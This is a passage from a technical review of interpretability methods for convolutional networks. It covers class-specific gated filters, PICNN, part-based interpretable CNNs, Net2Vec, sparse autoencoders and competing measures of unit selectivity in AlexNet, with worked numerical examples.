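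### Results with learned gates

Liang and colleagues compared gated and standard training on ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs. The number in a ResNet's name is its layer count. ImageNet here means the usual 1,000-class version.

| Dataset | Network | Filters in the last layer | Training | Accuracy | Mutual information score | L1-density (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 64 | Gated | 0.9192 | 0.1603 | 0.1000 (0.1) |
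| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 64 | Standard | 0.9169 | 0.1119 | |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 512 | Gated | 0.6784 | 0.6259 | 0.0016 (0.001) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 512 | Standard | 0.6976 | 0.5514 | |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the gated and standard networks differed by 23 images out of 10,000, about what chance alone would produce. On ImageNet, the gated network was 1.9 percentage points less accurate, which does not fit well with the claim in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. On six kinds of animal from the PASCAL VOC photographs, accuracy was 85.18% with gated training and 84.47% with standard training, a difference of 12 images out of 1,700. The two networks in that comparison also had different layers frozen during training.

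The mutual information score on CIFAR-10 rose by 43 per cent, from about a third of its maximum to about half. The filters became more informative about single classes but were still far from responding to only one class each. The ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because, with 1,000 equally common classes, the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a given class is only 0.008, so the definition cannot produce a score of 0.6. The calculation presumably included another step, such as sampling each class and the remaining images in equal numbers. The gated network scores higher than the standard one on ImageNet, but neither score is comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

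The densities show how much the classes shared filters. On CIFAR-10, the density equals its minimum to four decimal places. Each of the 64 columns contains a 1 and the gates add up to 64, so every other gate is 0. The relaxation allowed classes to share filters, but the cap on this network was tight enough to make the gates one-hot. In a separate analysis of 20 networks of the same design, Liang and colleagues found that each class had about six filters to itself and that the classes shared about four. Those networks presumably had a looser cap.

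The ImageNet layer had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes, so not every class could have its own filter. At a density of 0.0016, the gate values added up to about 820, an average of 1.6 per filter but only 0.8 per class. Many classes must therefore have depended on fractions of filters that mainly served other classes.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the filters responded to the classes that the gates assigned them to. In the CIFAR-10 network, the strongest entries of the gate matrix and of the mutual information matrix almost coincided. For correctly classified images, each class's average response pattern was most similar to that class's gate row. For misclassified images, the match was much looser, and pairs such as car and truck or ship and plane had similar patterns. Liang and colleagues suggest that shared filters, which respond to features common to two classes, cause such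 mistakes. If so, these filters were shared in practice even though this network's gates showed almost no sharing.

Class-specific filters had some benefits besides readability. Liang and colleagues trained a second classifier on the network's responses to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. With 2,000 training images per class, the detector's error fell from 4.08 to 3.25 per cent on one type of attack, and by smaller amounts on two others. Attacks that change a single pixel succeeded 2 per cent of the time against the gated network, compared with 14 per cent against the standard one. Liang and colleagues guess that the cause is a larger distance within classes and a smaller distance between them, but say that this guess needs checking. Better-separated classes would be expected to show the reverse. They also report that class-specific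 filters locate objects more precisely, and that removing the filters for planes stops the network from recognising planes.

### Correlations between filters

If filters specialise, those for different classes should detect different patterns. Liang and colleagues tested this by treating each filter's weights as a list of numbers and calculating the cosine between every pair of lists. A cosine of 1 means that two filters detect the same pattern, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated.

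For this experiment, the researchers fixed the gates by hand. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes had six filters to itself, and all the classes shared the remaining four. In AlexNet, each class had 25 filters to itself, and all the classes shared six. The researchers then plotted the cosines in a grid, with the filters for each class next to one another. The gated networks had blocks of high values along the diagonal and low values elsewhere, which means that filters for the same class resembled one another and were almost unrelated to filters for other classes. The standard networks had no visible pattern.

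When gates assign filters to classes, the cat filters learn overlapping patterns because features of cats tend to occur together. A dog filter should respond as little as possible to cats, so its weights should be close to perpendicular to the features that cats produce in the previous layer.

The blocks show that the filters' weights will follow an assignment a person has imposed, but not that training would discover such groups. The visual contrast with the standard networks also comes partly from the layout. A standard network has no assigned groups, so any similar filters will be scattered across the grid. Two of the numerical results do not depend on the layout. Gated training left fewer pairs of filters with a cosine above 0.1, and it roughly halved the average correlation between the filters that responded most strongly to different classes.

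In the standard network, one filter can be among the strongest for several classes, and the published formula then counts its correlation with itself, which is 1. Part of the halving may therefore come from classes no longer sharing filters, rather than from the weights of different filters becoming less alike. Either change would reduce entanglement, but only less similar weights would mean that the layer contains less duplication.

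### How gating by the true label leaks the answer

On the gated path, the network receives the true label along with the image. The label selects the gate row, and each class has a different row, so the pattern of open gates identifies the class regardless of what the filters respond to.

Suppose all three filters in the toy network have become useless and respond with 1 to every image. For a photograph labelled "cat", the cat row passes (1, 0, 1) to the classifier. With the same weights as before, the cat score is 1.6 and the dog score is 0.4. For a photograph labelled "dog", the dog row passes (0, 1, 0.5), and the scores are 0.3 for cat and 1.2 for dog. The gated path classifies every photograph correctly without any information from the image. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten would bring its error almost to zero.

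On the standard path, the same network scores every image 1.6 for cat and 1.4 for dog, so it classifies every image as a cat. The first term of the loss therefore rules out this extreme case. Leakage also can't have inflated the accuracies Liang and colleagues report, since they tested the networks without gates. The classifier could still reduce the gated loss by learning the gate patterns, which would leave less pressure on the filters to specialise.

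Leakage also weakens the definition of ideally class-specific filters, which requires that some one-hot gate matrix leave the network classifying about as well as before. For example, two filters might respond to cats with 0.6 and 0.5, and to dogs with 0.5 and 0.6. The classifier uses filter 1 as the cat score and filter 2 as the dog score. The standard path then classifies every image correctly, by a margin of 0.1. If the gates assign filter 1 to cats and filter 2 to dogs, the gated path is also always correct. The filters meet the definition even though they respond almost equally to both animals, with a selectivity index of only 0.09. The mutual information score would not reveal the problem either, because a response that is always 0.6 for one animal and 0.5 for the other identifies the animal perfectly.

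### PICNN: clusters, sampling and a pseudo-label

Guo and colleagues found the same shortcut in their own method, PICNN. When they used the true label to choose the filters, the error on the gated part of the network quickly fell to zero, which they call a trivial solution. The Class-Specific Gate uses the true label in the same way, though Guo and colleagues do not say that it has this problem.

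PICNN divides the filters of a late layer into clusters, one for each class. It has a discrimination pathway, which uses all the channels, and an interpretation pathway, which passes only one class's cluster to the same classifier. The loss is

L = L_dis + λL_int

where each term is the cross-entropy of one pathway, and λ is normally 2. There is no penalty on the number of open gates.

PICNN replaces the gate matrix with a matrix of probabilities. If the entry for "cat" and filter 3 is 0.7, then filter 3 joins the cat cluster in about 70 per cent of the draws. Each draw is a Bernoulli trial with a result of 1 or 0, so a filter is either fully in a cluster or fully out of it on any one pass, whereas the Class-Specific Gate can leave a gate partly open. The draws for different classes are independent, so a filter can still belong to more than one cluster.

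Random draws create a difficulty for training. Backpropagation needs to know how a small change in the probability would change the error, but a small change usually leaves the result of the draw as it was. Guo and colleagues rewrite the draw to get round this. They pick a random number ε between 0 and 1 and set

z = p + η

where p is the probability and z is the result. The correction η is 1 − p if p is at least ε, and −p otherwise. With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.4, η is 0.3 and z is 1. With ε = 0.9, η is −0.7 and z is 0. The chance of getting 1 is exactly p. During backpropagation, the method treats η as a constant, so a small increase in p counts as an equal increase in z.

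Guo and colleagues chose this method over Gumbel-Softmax, a common way of approximating such choices, because they argued that Gumbel-Softmax introduces a bias that builds up during training. Their rule is also an approximation, because η does change with p. Its slope is right on average only if the error changes linearly as the gate goes from 0 to 1, which is not generally true in a neural network. The experimental results are a better argument for it. On CIFAR-10 the two versions had almost the same accuracy (0.951 with Bernoulli draws and 0.950 with Gumbel-Softmax) and mutual information score (0.243 and 0.240). But when the researchers removed a class's own cluster, accuracy was 0.333 with Bernoulli draws and 0.910 with Gumbel-Softmax. Two networks can therefore have nearly equal mutual information scores and differ greatly in how much they depend on their class-specific filters.

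The interpretation pathway selects its cluster using a pseudo-label, so that the true label does not leak. The discrimination pathway first produces a probability for each class, and the method draws the pseudo-label at random according to those probabilities. If the network gives a photograph a 62 per cent chance of being a cat, the method uses the cat cluster in about 62 per cent of draws. The error is still measured against the true label.

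The three useless filters from the earlier example show what this achieves. Their discrimination pathway gives every image a 55 per cent chance of being a cat. The interpretation pathway would select the cat cluster for 55 per cent of the cats and 55 per cent of the dogs. If half the images are cats and half are dogs, it would be right only half the time, and the error could no longer fall to zero.

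The remedy is most effective early in training. As Guo and colleagues note, the pseudo-label gradually approaches the true label as the network improves. By the end, the choice of cluster again indicates the right class for nearly every training image. Although this information now comes from the network's own prediction, the classifier could still learn to repeat that prediction from the pattern of blocked channels, whatever the remaining filters respond to. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with PICNN had an accuracy of 0.951 on the discrimination pathway and 0.948 on the interpretation pathway. Class-specific filters could explain the close match, but so could leakage. An ordinary ResNet-18 with randomly assigned clusters reached only 0.588 on the interpretation pathway, but its classifier had never received blocked channels during training, so it could not have learned their patterns.

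PICNN raised the mutual information score of that ResNet-18 from 0.191 to 0.243, while accuracy stayed close to its original 0.952. It adds at most 5 per cent to the computation, and Guo and colleagues applied it to nine CNN designs and one transformer. Increasing λ from 0 to 10 raised the score unevenly and left accuracy stable. PICNN lost accuracy on datasets with many classes. When Guo and colleagues re-ran the Class-Specific Gate, they got much worse results than Liang and colleagues had reported.

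### Other ways to separate filters

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes Elite BackProp, which penalises most of the network's filters for each class and allows only a small "elite" group to respond strongly. The penalty applies directly to the filters' responses, so the method does not need a second path that reveals the label. In the framework that the review discusses, Elite BackProp is used to keep the number of filters per class small, so that a program that converts filter responses into logical rules produces a short list.

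*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) also argues that entanglement makes a CNN's features hard to interpret. Its Feature-Align CNN is designed to make the raw channels meaningful without further processing. The paper proves that the channels of the second-to-last layer are identical to the heat maps of Grad-CAM, a relative of the class activation map that weights each channel using gradients. An ordinary heat map needs a separate calculation for each class, whereas averaging this network's channels gives the maps for all classes at once. The result resembles the design of Lin and colleagues, in which each final channel was a map of confidence in one class.

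Researchers can also split a channel after training. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a ResNet-50 channel that responded strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The two produced different response patterns in the previous layer, and the researchers used that difference to rearrange the weights and split the channel in two. One new channel responded much more strongly to clocks and the other to cauliflowers. The method depends on distinct patterns, so it suits a channel that mixes clocks with cauliflowers better than one that responds to the same kind of fur on cats and dogs.

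## The view that classes or single filters are the wrong unit of explanation

A reader who knows that a filter responds only to cats still does not know what in the picture activates it. Some researchers therefore want each filter to stand for part of an object, such as a bird's head, instead of a whole class. Others reject the single filter as the unit of explanation, because a network may store one concept across many filters. A researcher can hold either objection without the other, since part filters are still interpreted one at a time and a combination of filters can still stand for a whole class.

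### Filters for parts

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) mentions a network that used people's eyes to decide whether they were wearing lipstick. Class-specific training could give such a network a filter that activated only on faces with lipstick, and someone inspecting it would see nothing wrong. Test accuracy might not reveal the problem either, since test images often share the biases of the training images. If each filter responded to one part of the face, someone inspecting the filters could see that the decision depended on the eyes.

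In an ordinary CNN, a late filter may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. Zhang and colleagues train each filter in the top convolutional layers of their interpretable CNN to respond to one part, without using part labels. Their method compares each filter's n-by-n output map with n² + 1 templates, or ideal maps. Each of the n² positive templates has a single peak at a different position, and the one negative template is for images that don't contain the part.

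With Zhang and colleagues' settings, a positive template on a 5-by-5 map is 1 at its peak, 0.2 one step away, −0.6 two steps away and −1 everywhere further off. The negative template is −1 everywhere. (The method also multiplies all these values by a small constant.) To measure fit, the method multiplies each response by the template's value at the same position and adds the results. Suppose a filter responds to a cat's head with 3 at one position and 1 at each of the four neighbouring positions, and perhaps also responds with 3 to a distant paw.

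| The filter responds to | Fit with the template for the head's position | Fit with the negative template |
|---|---|---|
| The head only | 3.8 | −7 |
| The head and a paw | 0.8 | −10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The response to the paw makes the fit poor. The method then turns each fit into a probability by comparing it with how well the filter's other maps fit the same template. Active maps all fit the negative template badly, so a blank map counts as a good match for it.

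The loss for a filter is minus the mutual information between its maps and the templates. Zhang and colleagues show that this equals a constant plus two entropies, which measure uncertainty:

filter loss = constant + H(category | map) + H(location | map)

The category term penalizes a map that leaves doubt about whether the image belongs to the filter's category. The penalty is 0 if there is no doubt and 0.69 if the chances are even. Among maps that match a positive template, the location term penalizes those with more than one peak. This penalty is 0 if the map matches one position, 0.69 if it matches two equally well, and 3.22 if it matches all 25 equally well. Zhang and colleagues assume that a pattern repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part, and they acknowledge that the left and right eyes may therefore need different filters.

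The network also multiplies each map by the template for the position where that map is strongest, and sets negative results to zero. This mask removes the response to the paw before it reaches the next layer, in testing as well as in training.

### How the interpretable CNN assigns a category

The category term makes these filters class-specific by design, but researchers who train class-specific filters describe them differently. Guo and colleagues call the training "class-agnostic", and Liang and colleagues list interpretable CNNs among the unsupervised methods. The loss formula supports these descriptions because it contains no class labels, but the training procedure does not support them.

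To adjust a filter, the method needs a template for each image to match. It first assigns the filter to the category whose images produce the largest total response on average. If a filter's total response averages 12 for cats, 9 for dogs and 4 for birds, it becomes a cat filter. Images labelled as cats should then match the positive template at the position where the filter responds most strongly, and all other images should match the negative template. Training therefore pushes the filter's responses to dogs and birds towards zero.

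Nobody chooses the categories in advance, and there is no gate matrix to learn. But each filter has exactly one category, whereas Liang and colleagues let similar classes share filters. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, an extended version of the work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) say this assumes that two categories do not share parts, because a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes look different in context. They also report that the separation is incomplete. A filter usually responds much more strongly to its own category than to others, but the size of its response is not enough to classify an image.

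### What the part filters achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on photographs of animals with labelled parts. They measured how often a filter's strongest responses overlapped its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2, a stricter threshold than the 0.04 of Network Dissection. They also measured location instability, which is how much the distance from the filter's peak response to landmarks such as the head varies between images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The table gives averages for networks trained to tell images of one kind of animal from other images in the PASCAL VOC collection.

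| Network | Overlap with a part, ordinary | Overlap with a part, interpretable | Instability, ordinary | Instability, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.096 |

The overlap figures probably overstate the method's advantage, because Zhang and colleagues computed them after the mask had removed responses far from the peak, and the ordinary networks had no mask. The instability figures are better evidence because the mask never moves the peak. However, they cover only the 100 images with the strongest responses for each filter and landmark. The interpretable networks also had an extra convolutional layer, and the extended version tests whether that layer explains the improvement. For birds, AlexNet's instability fell from 0.167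 to 0.157 with an ordinary extra layer and to 0.095 with an interpretable one, so most of the gain came from the method.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7 to 95.4 per cent at telling one animal from other images, but rose from 89.7 to 91.6 per cent at telling six animals apart. Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall a little when there are many categories, because each category then gets only a few filters.

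Most of the filters responded to heads. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the head is usually an animal's most distinctive part. Some filters had no obvious name, since a learned part may be a fragment of a named part or the joint between two.

### Regions of any shape

The templates restrict each filter to a compact, roughly round area. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) remove this restriction so that filters can also represent regions such as the sky. They object directly to class-specific filters because, they argue, such filters cannot represent finer patterns like parts and regions.

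Their compositional CNN divides a layer's filters into groups and trains each group to respond to the same part or region. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their maps across the training images, plus 1, so it runs from 0 to 2. For each group, training tries to increase

(total similarity within the group) / (total similarity between the group's filters and all filters in the layer)

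With two groups of two filters, the ratio is 0.6 if all four filters are unrelated and 0.67 if the filters in each group match perfectly. It reaches 1 if the two groups' responses are also perfectly opposed. The ratio does not favour any particular shape. After each pass through the training images, a standard clustering method regroups the filters.

This ratio does not use class labels, so "class-agnostic" fits it well. For networks with several categories, however, Shen and colleagues add a term that does use the labels and pushes each group to respond to very few categories. Their results for six animals do not show that the filters represented parts, because the concepts used in scoring were whole animals and their backgrounds, and a filter that responded to whole cats could score well.

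The tests on one category at a time did use parts, such as the head and torso. When Shen and colleagues compared networks whose filters covered the same share of the image, the compositional filters were more consistent than those of ordinary or interpretable CNNs. The ordinary filters were barely more consistent than randomly shuffled maps. That result seems to conflict with the detectors Bau and colleagues found, but Shen and colleagues averaged over all filters and counted only a few broad concepts per animal.

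Guo and colleagues later trained a compositional ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and obtained a mutual information score of 0.067, compared with 0.191 for the ordinary network. The low score could mean either that the filters had learned nothing clear or that they had learned regions as intended, since a filter for the sky barely helps to tell a photograph of a bird from one of a plane.

### Net2Vec: concepts spread over many filters

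One argument against single filters as the unit of explanation is that a layer can have fewer filters than there are concepts to represent. AlexNet has 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, while the image collection used in Network Dissection has labels for 1,197 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a network that has to interpret complex scenes must represent at least some concepts by combinations of filters.

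They tested this on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they found the single filter that best outlined the concept, much as Network Dissection does. They then learned a weight for every filter in the layer so that the weighted combination outlined the concept as well as possible. At each position, the method adds the weights of the filters whose responses exceed their thresholds and marks the position as part of the concept if the total is positive.

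Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1 for a fur filter, 2 for a snout filter and −1.5 for a wool filter. A patch of a dog's back activates only the fur filter, so the total is 1 and the method marks it as dog. A patch of a sheep activates the fur and wool filters, so the total is −0.5 and the method rejects it. The fur filter alone would have marked both patches. In a separate test, Fong and Vedaldi used weighted averages of the responses to decide whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image.

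They chose the filters and weights on one set of images and scored them on another. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detect it in the image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

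Most of the exceptions involved very small objects or concepts with few training examples, where the many weights overfitted. A concept did not need the whole layer. Performance at outlining peaked at about 16 filters for objects and about 8 for parts and materials, while colours needed about 128. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-filter version as a baseline, alongside full Net2Vec and Network Dissection.

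A weighted combination of filters is expected to outperform a single filter, because choosing one filter amounts to setting all the other weights to zero. The size of the gain is more informative. Combining filters improved average performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by five to six in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi also found that the best single filter for "dog" missed the dog completely in many photographs. The usual intersection-over-union (IoU) score doesn't reveal these misses, because it pools the pixels of all the images before dividing intersection by union.

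Single filters also responded to several concepts. Filter 66 in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of the filters were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. This is weaker evidence, because that layer has only 64 filters for 682 concepts, an average of more than ten concepts per filter.

Explanations based on single filters and on combinations of filters partly agree. For 82 per cent of the concepts in the last layer, the filters that best matched a concept on their own also tended to get the largest positive weights in the combination. The best filter is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for a concept, but it doesn't fully show where the network represents it.

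Net2Vec doesn't show whether a network uses a particular combination of filters to classify an image. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights for each combination themselves, so a good outline of a dog shows only that the layer contains the information needed to draw it. They also studied only networks with ordinary training, where Liang and colleagues would expect to find shared filters.

### The demand for a test that could fail

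Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers trust selective units partly because a "cat neuron" is easier and more pleasant to think about than a layer with hundreds of units. This ease encourages three assumptions that often go untested: that a unit's example images represent its behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct share of the task, and that it is typical of the network.

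They illustrate the problem with a series of hypotheses:

- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network works. No result could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. This can fail, but finding such neurons reveals little, because they could exist without mattering.
- If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, silencing selective neurons should reduce accuracy. This makes a causal prediction.
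- Silencing neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations, removing the component of its activity that lies along a curve-selective mixture of neurons should do more damage.

The last hypothesis is the most useful because testing it would compare two competing explanations. But a mixture can involve many neurons, so removing it might do more damage just because more activity is lost. A fair test would have to control for the amount of activity removed.

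Leavitt and Morcos support their warning with several experiments, including their own, in which they trained networks to be less selective. In another, from 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest silenced a "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues had found in a language network two years earlier, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos also cite contrary results. Dalvi and colleagues found that silencing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than silencing less selective ones, and Amjad and colleagues found signs of a mild benefit from selectivity when they silenced many units together.

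The argument is mainly about how to support claims about units, and does not show that all such claims are false. Leavitt and Morcos praise an experiment by Bau and colleagues in which changing sets of units in an image generator controlled whether windows or people appeared. A table of the class each filter responds to most strongly does not meet this standard, but class-specific training can. The gate matrix gives a testable prediction of which class's accuracy should fall when particular filters are turned off.

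### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

Net2Vec needs a list of labelled concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful combinations without one. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the responses of a layer in a finished network, whose weights they leave alone. If x is the list of responses to one image, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and each z, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. There are usually many more latents than channels, but only a few may be active for any one image.

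A layer with two channels might give (0.8, 0.6) for clocks, (0.8, 0) for cauliflowers and (0, 0.8) for lamps. Channel 1 responds to clocks and cauliflowers, and channel 2 to clocks and lamps, so neither has a single meaning. An autoencoder with three latents can give each object its own direction. The limit on active latents favors this solution. Without that limit, the autoencoder could drop the clock direction and represent a clock as the cauliflower output plus 0.75 times the lamp output, which equals (0.8, 0.6).

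*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which 16 could be active at once. Giving more weight in training to features that already had a single meaning produced latents with clearer meanings.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models trained on both images and text, and scores how close each unit comes to having a single meaning. Wider autoencoders, and those that allowed fewer active latents, produced more single-meaning units. The pattern was very similar with either of the two image networks used to compute the score. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties to autoencoders that already cap the number of active latents, to make them more interpretable.

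The aim is for each direction to have one meaning, but the meaning need not be a class and the direction need not match a single channel. A direction for "wheel" would be a success even though cars, trucks and buses all have wheels. Class-specific training decides in advance that the meanings are classes and the directions are channels.

Some measurements favour class-specific latents over latents for features that several classes share. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* scores a latent by taking the images that activate it most strongly and finding the share that belong to their most common class. A perfect wheel latent would score only 33 per cent if those images were divided equally between cars, trucks and buses, while a latent for one kind of car could score 100 per cent.

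### What analysis after training leaves in place

Liang and colleagues object that explaining a finished network leaves its filters as entangled as before. This objection applies to both Net2Vec and sparse autoencoders. Guo and colleagues cite Net2Vec's finding that several filters jointly encode a concept, but draw the opposite conclusion, that training should change so the filters jointly encoding a class belong to that class alone.

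The reply is strongest against explanations that depend on something outside the network. The dog weights in Net2Vec and the directions of an autoencoder are learned in a separate round of training, and a reader has to trust that they describe what the network computes. With class-specific filters, the named units are channels the classifier itself uses. Ji and colleagues add that explanations produced after training often take a lot of computation.

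It gives weaker support to the claim that entanglement must be removed before anyone can understand a network. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment scrambled the units' meanings without changing any prediction. Entanglement can therefore result from a researcher's choice to describe the layer by its channels, and a description that uses other directions may be just as faithful. Researchers can also sometimes change the channels after training, as Hesse and colleagues did by splitting one in two.

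## How selective the filters really are

Whether a layer looks entangled also depends on how researchers measure selectivity, because a unit can score almost perfectly on one measure and poorly on another. Gale and colleagues, who dispute that ordinary CNNs contain object detectors, applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet, the subject of many earlier claims about selective units.

### Several measures for the same units

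AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by two hidden layers of fully connected neurons, called fc6 and fc7. The researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of 233 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 neurons in fc6 and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7. Their main measures were:

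- **Precision:** the share of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly that belong to a single class. This is an automatic version of the test in which Zhou and colleagues asked raters for a common theme and accepted units above 0.75.
- **Selectivity index:** the index described earlier, except that the comparison is with the average over all images outside the class.
- **Recall at perfect precision:** the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from any other class.
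- **Maximum informedness:** the unit's best performance as a yes-or-no test for a class. A threshold divides the images into those above and those below. Recall is the share of the class's images that fall above it, specificity is the share of all other images that fall below it, and informedness is recall + specificity − 1. The measure takes the highest value over all classes and thresholds. A useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

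A unit with a recall of 1 at perfect precision is localist in the sense Bowers and colleagues used for their word-list networks. Gale and colleagues found no such units in AlexNet. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for an fc7 neuron that favoured Monarch butterflies, so at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch images did.

How selective a unit appears depends heavily on the measure. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Of the 100 images that most strongly activated the hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, only 11 were from the same class. Across units, precision and the index had a correlation of 0.38, and maximum informedness had a correlation of at most 0.15 with any other selectivity measure.

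The index is often high because most units are inactive for most images, so any class that activates a unit moderately has an average response many times higher than the unit's overall average. The index is often almost as high for a unit's second-best class as for its best. In fc6, it averaged 0.844 for the best class and 0.821 for the second-best. One fc7 neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan.

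Gale and colleagues also constructed two extreme cases. A unit that responds to one image out of a class of 100, and to nothing else, has an index of 1. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but always slightly more to one class, has an index of only 0.06, even though the images it responds to most strongly all come from that class.

### A "Monarch butterfly detector"

The most detailed example is fc6 neuron 1199, which would easily meet Zhou and colleagues' standard for a Monarch detector.

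| Measure | Value for fc6 neuron 1199 |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 |
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Recall at perfect precision | At most 0.08 |

Of the 60 images that activate the neuron most strongly, 59 are Monarchs. But the test used only images that AlexNet had classified correctly, and 1,241 of these were Monarchs, so a threshold just below the top 60 catches less than 5 per cent of them. The rest are spread over the whole range of responses, and 72 do not activate the neuron at all. AlexNet must have recognised those 72 using other units.

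Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness, over 99 per cent of the images above it are not Monarchs. This is nearly compatible with an informedness of 0.82 because Monarchs make up only 1,241 of the 721,536 images, or about one in 580.

The published figures do not give recall and specificity separately. If 94 per cent of the Monarchs and 12 per cent of the other images exceeded the threshold, recall would be 0.94 and specificity 0.88, which gives the reported informedness of 0.94 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.82.

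| Images | Total | Share above the threshold | Number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 1,241 | 94% | 1,167 |
| Everything else | 720,295 | 12% | 86,435 |

Only 1,167 of the 87,602 images above the threshold are Monarchs, so 98.7 per cent of the alarms are false. This is about as high as the figure can go. No threshold above zero can catch more than 94 per cent of the Monarchs, because 72 of them produce no response. Since the unit's informedness is 0.82, at most about 12 per cent of the other images can be above the threshold. The statement that over 99 per cent of the alarms are false is therefore slightly too high. It is also too high for the unit with the highest informedness, another Monarch unit with a score of 0.91, for which the counts allow at most about 98 per cent. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

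The number of classes matters much more. The next table uses the same hypothetical unit, which responds to 94 per cent of images in its class and 12 per cent of other images, and varies only the number of equally common classes.

| Number of classes | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With a thousand classes, even a unit that responded to every image of its class and to only 1 per cent of the others would give about ten false alarms for each correct detection. The share of false alarms depends on how rare the class is as well as on the unit, so a share measured on ImageNet can't be compared with one measured on CIFAR-10.

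The paper's terminology makes the result look worse than it is. Its methods section defines the false alarm rate as the share of images from other classes that fall above the threshold, but the figure it reports is the share of images above the threshold that come from other classes. For neuron 1199, the rate as defined is at most 18 per cent, because a higher rate would make an informedness of 0.82 impossible. A reader who applied that definition to the reported figure would conclude that the neuron responds strongly to nearly everything, when its activation stays below the threshold for about 83 per cent of the images.

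The aeroplane unit of Bau and colleagues shows how much a filter's apparent selectivity depends on the choice of measure. The unit picked out airliners and warplanes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the Monarch neuron's 0.82. If the unit was equally accurate on aeroplanes and on other images, and its two classes were as common as the others, about 99 per cent of the ImageNet images it flagged would also be false positives. Bau and colleagues took their result as evidence that the unit had learned to detect aeroplanes, while Gale and colleagues took a somewhat better result as evidence that the Monarch neuron had not learned to detect butterflies.

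### How strict should the test be?

Gale and colleagues accept that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. Requiring a unit to separate one class perfectly from all others would be extreme, and they suggest that a more reasonable requirement might be a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Neuron 1199 fails this test at both of the thresholds they describe. At the higher one it misses 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarchs, and at the lower one false alarms far outnumber hits. They do not report whether it passes at a threshold in between, where it would have to detect at least 621 Monarchs with false alarms on fewer than 0.09 per cent of the other images.

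Recall at perfect precision also has a weakness, because one image can ruin a unit's score. Bowers and colleagues tested their recurrent network on 1,000 invented words, whereas a unit in AlexNet could have no exceptions among more than 700,000 photographs. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a picture of a flower with a butterfly on it can count as an error. Gale and colleagues partly address this by also using a version that tolerates 5 per cent of false alarms, and they found a similar pattern. They acknowledge that the size of the networks might explain why localist units appeared in the recurrent networks but not in AlexNet, although their absence fits Bowers' view that such units develop when a network has to hold several things in memory at once.

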